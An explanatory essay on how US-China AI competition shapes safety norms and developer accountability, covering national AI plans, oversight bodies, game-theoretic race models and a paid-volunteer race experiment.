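# How competition between states in AI affects safety norms and accountability

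## What states compete over and how AI developers are held to account

Interstate AI competition is rivalry between governments, and between developers in different countries, to have the most capable or most widely used artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main competitors. Private companies do most of the development, especially frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest current capability. These companies also compete with domestic rivals for customers, staff and investment. So when a company weakens a safeguard or a government drops a rule, it is often hard to tell whether foreign competition contributed.

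### What governments want from AI

The Trump administration set out its aims in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, a federal policy plan that describes the country as being in a race for global dominance. In the introduction, the administration argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprinted the introduction with experts' notes in its commentary series *Noteworthy* (2025).

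States use their bluntest language about the military advantages they hope to gain from AI. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, called military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". Suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, apparently including testing rules that rest only on department policy. The Secretary of War adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system reliably does what its makers intend. The memo never defines the word, and in a document about clearing away bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. The sentence is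 therefore weaker evidence of indifference to AI safety than it first appears, and the waiver power is clearer evidence.

China's published plans put economic growth first. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, by which time the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. As a civilian economic plan, it is a poor guide to military aims. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

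Control of technical standards is the least familiar of these aims. A standard might specify how to test a model or how two AI systems exchange data. If a country's practices become the international standard, its companies can sell abroad without redesigning their products, and its assumptions about safety and privacy spread with those products. The American plan calls for exporting American models, hardware and standards to allies and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China's State Council also wants closer coordination of technical standards, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. This rivalry affects safety directly because the same bodies can define what counts as adequate testing.

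### The most capable model or the most used one

A country can have the best AI model and still gain little from it. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, distinguished a state's capacity to make breakthroughs first (innovation) from its capacity to spread them through its economy (diffusion). Ding argued that diffusion is often the better predictor of long-run growth. Observers who counted Soviet breakthroughs after the Second World War overrated the Soviet Union, which was bad at putting them to use. Ding also cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from foreign knowledge, so a country can profit from technology it did not invent. Ding made an exception for military power, where being first may matter more, though even there an army can field a new system long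 before most of its units can use it.

American companies focus more on capability and Chinese ones more on adoption, partly because American companies have more money to spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, Chan reported, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. American export controls also keep Chinese companies from getting the best chips. Chinese developers, some months behind at the frontier, have therefore worked on efficiency and robots, and many release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) describes the national strategy as building cheap, open and exportable systems.

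The two countries' aims overlap. The American plan calls for both the most powerful systems and leadership in using them, while DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Some writers, including Kulacki (2025) in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, nevertheless doubt that the two countries are in the same race.

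When states compete over capability, developers have fewer weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is when most testing happens. Competition over adoption pushes prices down and favours open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release, but it might also reward caution. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that people will not use systems they distrust, so safeguards and outside testing are preconditions for wide use.

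Their own figures seem to weaken this claim. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and they attribute the gap to decades of technology visibly improving daily life in China. If trust can come from that experience, a developer can win users without much testing. Similarly, Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, although American government testers found them easier to "jailbreak", which means using prompts to get past their safeguards.

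### Safety norms and accountability

A safety norm is a shared expectation about testing, safeguards or restraint, whether or not any law enforces it. Two such norms are that developers check, before release, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and that they let outsiders run their own tests. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common measures of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though there is little evidence yet on how well they work over time. A company loses little by keeping a voluntary norm while its competitors also keep it, but once it suspects that one of them has stopped, it stands to lose market share by continuing. If each competitor then lowers its safeguards because others have done so or might, the result is a race to the bottom.

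Accountability is a developer's or government's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, and applies to companies with little change. Bovens calls the body a forum. The consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation, and they only have to be possible, so a forum that examines a decision and approves it has still held someone to account.

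A safety report on a company's website fails this test of accountability because no particular reader has the right to demand a better answer. The report provides transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability.

A frontier developer may have to answer to quite a few bodies, and they differ most in how they find things out.

| Body | How it learns what happened | What it can do |
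|---|---|---|
| Company board | Reports from managers | Delay a release, dismiss the chief executive |
| Outside evaluators | Access that the developer grants | Publish a finding, refuse to endorse |
| Government testing institutes | Agreements with developers, tests of public models | Publish, warn other agencies |
| Regulators | Legal demands for documents | Fine the developer, restrict a product |
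| Courts | Evidence that the parties must disclose | Award damages, order or forbid conduct |
| Legislatures | Hearings and subpoenas | Change the law, cut or grant money |
| Press | Interviews, leaks, public records | Damage a reputation, prompt others to act |
| Whistleblowers | Their own work inside the company | Supply evidence to any of the above |

Few of these can hold developers to account alone. Evaluators and testing institutes resemble the ombudsmen and audit offices that Bovens describes, which can expose a failure but depend on a parliament to act on it. Whistleblowers have no formal role in judging developers, but several other bodies could not judge them without the information whistleblowers provide.

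The strength of these arrangements also varies by place. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the expert report of the same name. In April 2026, Chan found that policy on AI risks was largely undeveloped and mostly controlled by the companies, despite the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing institute.

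The same government may regulate a developer, buy its models for the armed forces and want it to beat Chinese competitors. The Department of War memo requires officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that a supplier's usage policies cannot limit what the military does with a model. An official who needs a model quickly is in a poor position to ask whether its developer tested it properly.

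### Four channels

Rivalry between states could affect investment, release decisions, international agreements and how oversight works. Each of these effects could strengthen or weaken safety practice.

Investment is the simplest thing states compete over. Governments and companies that fear falling behind spend more on capability, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would draw both time and money away from safety research. But fear of a rival can also increase safety funding. The American plan emphasizes dominance, yet it includes investment in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), the control of AI systems and better evaluations. Safety's share of spending matters, and so does whether the work finishes in time, because the time available can shrink even as the safety budget grows.

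Release decisions cover when a model comes out, how much testing it gets first, and who can use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, describes the risk that developers or states in a race will release unsafe and error-prone systems. Rivalry can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). These restrictions don't make the models themselves safer.

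International agreements matter because a government can stop a race to the bottom among its own companies by binding them all to one rule, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a country may hold back safety measures that slow its developers if it thinks other countries have no comparable ones. Verifying that each party is keeping its word would ease this problem, but rival governments are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors as intermediaries. The proposal has an obvious weakness, because an auditor must be based in some country and each side would need to believe that the other's intelligence services had not compromised it.

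Competition between states can weaken oversight without changing any model, which makes this channel the easiest to overlook. A legislature may drop a bill, or a regulator may ask fewer questions, after someone argues that the rule would help China. President Trump has made that argument against stronger regulation. One anonymous participant in the study of 272 experts linked race dynamics to more lobbying for deregulation. This is a single opinion, but it is easy to check against particular bills. Rivalry can also strengthen oversight, at least on security matters. The American plan calls for the government to be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks.

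### Judging whether rivalry was the cause

Competition between states could strengthen or weaken safety norms and accountability, so each case needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competitors who each act reasonably can produce an outcome that is bad for all of them. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can offset the pressure to do so.

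A rival's move cannot have caused a change in conduct that came before it, unless the decision-makers saw the move coming. If the change came afterward, the timing alone is not enough to show that the move caused it, because somebody in this industry releases something almost every week and so almost any change will closely follow a release.

Private records are much better evidence than speeches of whether a rival influenced a company's decision. China is a convenient public justification for something a company wanted to do anyway, and a company that really was reacting to a Chinese release may prefer not to admit it.

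Domestic commerce, ideology or cost would often explain the change as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to an ordinary market failure in which a product's maker has too little reason to spend money preventing harm that falls on third parties. This failure would exist even without competition between states. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise traces a possible race to the bottom to commercial pressure between laboratories. Ideology is a separate cause, because a government that dislikes regulation on principle will cut it whether or not it is competing with China.

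Northgate, an invented company in California, has promised to test every new model for eight weeks before release. In March, a Chinese developer publishes a model about as good as Northgate's best, while an American competitor also launches a model and takes two of Northgate's largest customers. In April, Northgate releases its next model after three weeks of testing, and its chief executive tells a Senate hearing that America could not wait. The answers to the first two questions point clearly to interstate rivalry, but the lost customers and the expensive chips that testing ties up explain the early release at least as well.

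Internal emails could show whether rivalry with China led Northgate to shorten its schedule. If managers cut it in February without mentioning China, the chief executive gave the Senate an excuse. If they kept the eight weeks after the American launch and dropped them the morning after the Chinese one, rivalry is the better explanation. The published safety report would not include either fact. A court or a Senate committee could demand the emails, or an employee might leak them. Even then, the product chief who set the date, the safety team that signed off and the board that never asked could each blame the others, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Without the emails, there is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

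## Mathematical models of an AI race

Nobody can observe how a real company would have behaved if China were not in the race. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the number of competitors, or how much they mind losing to each other, and work out what each would then do. The answer holds only under the model's assumptions, and most of the papers below use numbers chosen to illustrate a mechanism.

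### Safety as the price of speed

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In its model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

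A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. The other important parameter is μ, which sets how much capability matters relative to cutting corners in deciding the winner. When μ is large, cutting corners achieves little.

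Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth when they wrote. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. The Nash equilibrium is the choice of s from which no team can gain by changing its own s alone. To find it, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

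- It gains a better chance of winning, by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and watching an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- It loses something in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. In those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

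se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

If μ is at least ne, the teams take full precautions (s = 1). The equilibrium is also stable, because when all teams are more careful than the equilibrium level, each gains more than it loses by reducing precautions slightly, and when all are less careful, they increase precautions again.

When μ = 1, two teams with enmity e = 1 choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and e falls to 0.5, then s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 and the risk disappears. Such a clean result is unlikely outside the model, but in general lower enmity never raises the risk.

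The model represents hostility between states with e, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. An American company that loses to another American company loses money, perhaps a lot of it, but its owners and staff still live under the same government. A government that expects a foreign winner to dominate it militarily has a higher e, close to 1. Nationality affects nothing else in the model, so talk of global dominance matters only if the people choosing the safety level believe it. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe a state that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. They suggested that rivals could lower e by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In the model, each of these measures would make the teams more careful, even though none is a safety rule.

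Because a team's score in the model is c − s, precautions can only slow the team down. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that careful developers win more users, as Klaassen and McDonald argue they do.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses the safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

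If all teams have full information, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops competing when these values are equal, at s = Δ/e. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

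With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This is a problem for governments because public test scores already show each side roughly where the other stands, and any agreement on restraint would require them to disclose more.

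Later work complicates this result. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes some models in which an actor that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, so accurate information would have been safer. In such a case, an exaggerated report of Chinese progress could do more damage than an accurate one. In other models, a team learns that it is hopelessly behind and gives up. All these models also assume that teams calculate an equilibrium. Real players may not, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) set out to test whether they do.

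### More competitors, or fewer

A government that fears a foreign rival may want to merge its own laboratories into a national champion, which would reduce the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than risk-taking in determining who wins. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

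*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the chance of doom if AGI arrives.

Their more surprising result is that above a critical market size, firms race to achieve AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Below that size, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, and why some firms ask for regulation, since a rule that binds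 everyone would free them from a race they would rather avoid.

The same threshold determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms can put resources into both speed and safety. Cutting off a developer's chip supply could therefore make its models less safe.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier found the opposite effect of adding competitors. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, the most reckless of them determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, and further competitors reduce the recklessness. Because the same economist derived both results from assumptions that seem reasonable, the models are poor support for a confident claim that merging American laboratories would make them safer.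 A merger would also leave competition from Chinese laboratories in place.

### The prize and the shared hazard

A developer has an incentive to hurry both because it wants to beat others to a prize and because it bears only part of the danger that hurrying creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which either incentive can be removed.

In one model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival to a commercial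 prize by 2.5.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, before a laboratory will accept it. If one rule binds all three laboratories, one of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so the only cost of waiting is that profits come later. Gan puts that cost at 0.25% a month, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least that much hazard. A laboratory deciding alone, with no prize for speed, counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. Competing for the prize raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%. A racing laboratory therefore refuses some delays that would remove more than thirty times the hazard needed to justify them under a common rule.

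| Regime | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, hazard still shared | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the top row are mostly inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories chose to spend 50%. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on those guesses. The last row may be the most useful for policy, because governments are unlikely to ask an industry to spend almost nothing on new capabilities for more than five years.

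The two incentives multiply each other, so the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which incentive is removed first. In the table, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger that its own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to make the laboratories choose the assumed speed.

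This model includes no foreign government. Its three companies, all in one country, reach a very dangerous speed for commercial reasons alone, so haste by itself is weak evidence of a foreign cause. Rivalry between states could still do harm, since a government could enlarge the prize with contracts and subsidies.

One careful company achieves little in Gan's calibration. If it alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk stays at 57%. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. Forcing every laboratory to spend 25% on safety also has a limited effect in Gan's calibration. The laboratories raise capability research to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the risk is still 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which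 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

Open publication slows the race. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, so the competition disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances every other laboratory's capabilities, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. The laboratories then choose the same pace without a regulator as they would under a common rule.

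Real publication is slower and less complete than in the model, and either shortcoming gives companies a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign readers. A government trying to keep its lead over China will see them as the main reason to forbid publication, so rivalry between states could block one of the model's two remedies. An open-weight release would not be enough by itself, because it shares a finished model but may leave the research behind it secret.

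Gan acknowledges other limits of the model. Each laboratory fixes its research share once for the whole period, earns nothing from customers during that time, and cannot react when a rival pulls ahead.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how rivals react to each other. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed pace g, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur and end both firms' profits, and the chance of this usually grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β.

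"Pacing" means both firms advance along the threshold together. Whether they can sustain this depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the risk of racing from the threshold.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last. A firm can always secure at least the value of a joint race by racing itself, and here that is worth more than pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
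- Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firm in front would do better to slow down for a while even if the other never did.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. When the firms are level, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing together about 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races, and this small difference is enough to sustain the race. With the same technology, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

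Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but think their results might extend to the United States and China. If so, the effect of hostility is less simple than in the older model. The parameter closest to enmity is β, the harm done by a rival's progress. In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant above the threshold, a larger β lowers the first cutoff and does not change the second. Pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger because a joint race is worth less to both sides, but racing remains possible too.

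If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, a longer delay in detection lets a cheat build a bigger lead. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. A company that tests for eight weeks before release, as the fictional Northgate promised, lengthens the delay unless it tells others what it is testing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while moderate trust makes it possible either that both stop at once or that they race to disaster.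 Better monitoring does not always help when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

These results concern a different kind of information from the finding that ignorance is safest, so the two need not conflict. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is before making a single choice, and a close race makes them reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is cooperating in time to respond. For states, this favours inspections that reveal whether a training run is taking place over inspections that reveal how capable the resulting model is, although in practice it may be hard to learn the first without the second.

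### An agreement between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, applies the takeoff model to two countries. In the calibration, the follower is six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from spillovers from the leader. If the leader halts, these spillovers dwindle as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. On these assumptions, the warning that China will overtake a paused United States is correct, but China would do so only after a year. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are again targets from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them.

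While the follower races, a domestic cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's own AI safer but the world as a whole less safe. The cap slows the leader's development late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. This result is the strongest support in these papers for the claim that one country should not regulate alone, but it depends on when the rule causes the delay. A rule that reserves a minimum share of computing power for safety spreads the delay over the whole period.

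In the paper's model, a 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% under a race to 27%. A 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the danger lasts until the second country has finished too, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%. No other assumption in the paper affects the case for a pause as much.

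Gan models whether two countries would comply with a pause in AI development. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret without being caught, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, both race. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, because the other restarts its programme. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%, so inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in three in time to remove the incentive to cheat.

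The parties have to catch a secret programme before it closes the gap, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on, because growing computing power could let the programme advance faster. The follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Catching a third of cheats in less time costs more, and in the example the cost exceeds the agreement's value to the parties after 18.9 months. Matched safety research in both countries extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than any of these limits.

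The game's payoffs depend on the values placed on survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the underlying takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still completes its takeoff first. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have little reason to fear such cheating. Deterrence is also a weak standard of safety, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

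### Whether a larger catastrophe deters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. The outcome depends on how bad losing control would be, how much better it is to win than to lose, the gap between the two states, and how uncertain the technology is.

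When the harm from losing control would be small and the states are nearly level, both race. When the harm would be very large, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and under others the leading state pauses while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when there is less certainty about whether superintelligence is possible or when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

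Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the cost they perceive, and that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence is largely open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what a defence ministry believes. In a January 2026 memo, the US Department of War put the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of losing control, if it was using "alignment" in the technical sense.

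*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does not deter states from deploying. The catastrophe would strike both the state that deploys first and the state that waits, so the same loss appears in the payoffs for deploying and for waiting, and cancels out when a state compares them. A worse catastrophe also widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational states deploy even though the expected value is negative, because the point at which they deploy stays the same while more of those deployments have negative expected value. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the race would still be winner-takes-all after them.

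The two papers differ in one assumption, whether a state's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Let D be the damage from the catastrophe, p its probability if the state races and q its probability if the state holds back. Holding back reduces the expected damage by (p − q) × D. If p and q are equal, this reduction is zero however large D is. If q is even slightly smaller than p, a large enough D makes restraint the better choice.

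Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default and waiting does not protect a state. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses removes the risk from its own programme, and if both states pause, no risk remains. Tan draws much the same distinction in discussing earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study states that can still decide whether to start.

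Which assumption fits the United States and China depends partly on the facts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, Chinese acceleration is not a fixed default, and American conduct could still affect it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further, arguing that racing is in nobody's self-interest because cooperation would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk. But a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may have to plan as if Tan were right.

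Tan proposes two solutions, which are to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the full harm to both players, or to share the prize. A court can impose liability on a company, but no comparable court exists for the United States or China, so only sharing the prize seems workable between states. It would work much like lower enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

### Deterrence by sabotage

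States might also restrain each other by threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made an argument of this kind in 2025. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. In Gan's game, the threat would reduce the payoff of 3.2 from a successful secret advance. A state that expects to lose its data centres before it can use its lead has little reason to seek one. Neither side needs to trust the other, and the threat could work even without a treaty.

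The main objection is that the threat depends on the attacker recognising a dangerous project before it succeeds and telling it apart from ordinary commercial work, and that a mistake could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that assessments of what a system can do are often wrong. A state might strike a harmless data centre or miss a hidden one. A rival that feared a strike, even mistakenly, might attack first in a crisis.

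Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might be preferable to racing, but note that advances in technology can make it temporary. This could happen if, as in Gan's figures, a secret programme needs 12 months to catch up at the start but under 6 two years later. The other side would then have less than half as long to find the programme, decide that it is dangerous and disable it.

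## Experiments with people and AI models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a technology race by pairing paid volunteers online and having each run a company that competed against the other's.

### How the game works

In each round, both players choose a Safe or an Unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move adds 1.0 to a player's progress and an Unsafe move adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average race has nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 points each.

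Players also earn a few points each round. If both choose Safe, they get 1 each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6. In any single round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player does.

At the end of the race, a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but a player who loses never suffers a setback, however many Unsafe moves they made.

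Suppose Mara and Jon play with a maximum risk of 60%, and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Mara | Jon | Points (Mara, Jon) | Total progress (Mara, Jon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1.0, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5.5, 5.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1.0, 1.0 | 6.5, 6.0 |

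Mara wins with 108.4 points, but three of her five moves were Unsafe, so she has a 36% chance of losing them all. Her expected payoff is 69.4 points. Jon keeps his 6.6 points, worth 13p. If Mara had played Safe in round 4, they would have tied, each with 57 points, a 24% risk of losing them and an expected payoff of 43.3. Her third Unsafe move therefore raised her expected payoff by 26.1 points and reduced Jon's by 36.7.

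Two players who always choose Safe average 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average about 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players would do better if both stayed Safe, but a player who expects the other to stay Safe can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once.

### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 people in 172 pairs. The participants were 28 years old on average and 44% were South African. Each got £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

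The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict how often people chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points, but the gamble they picked did not significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe.

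Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Its difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference.

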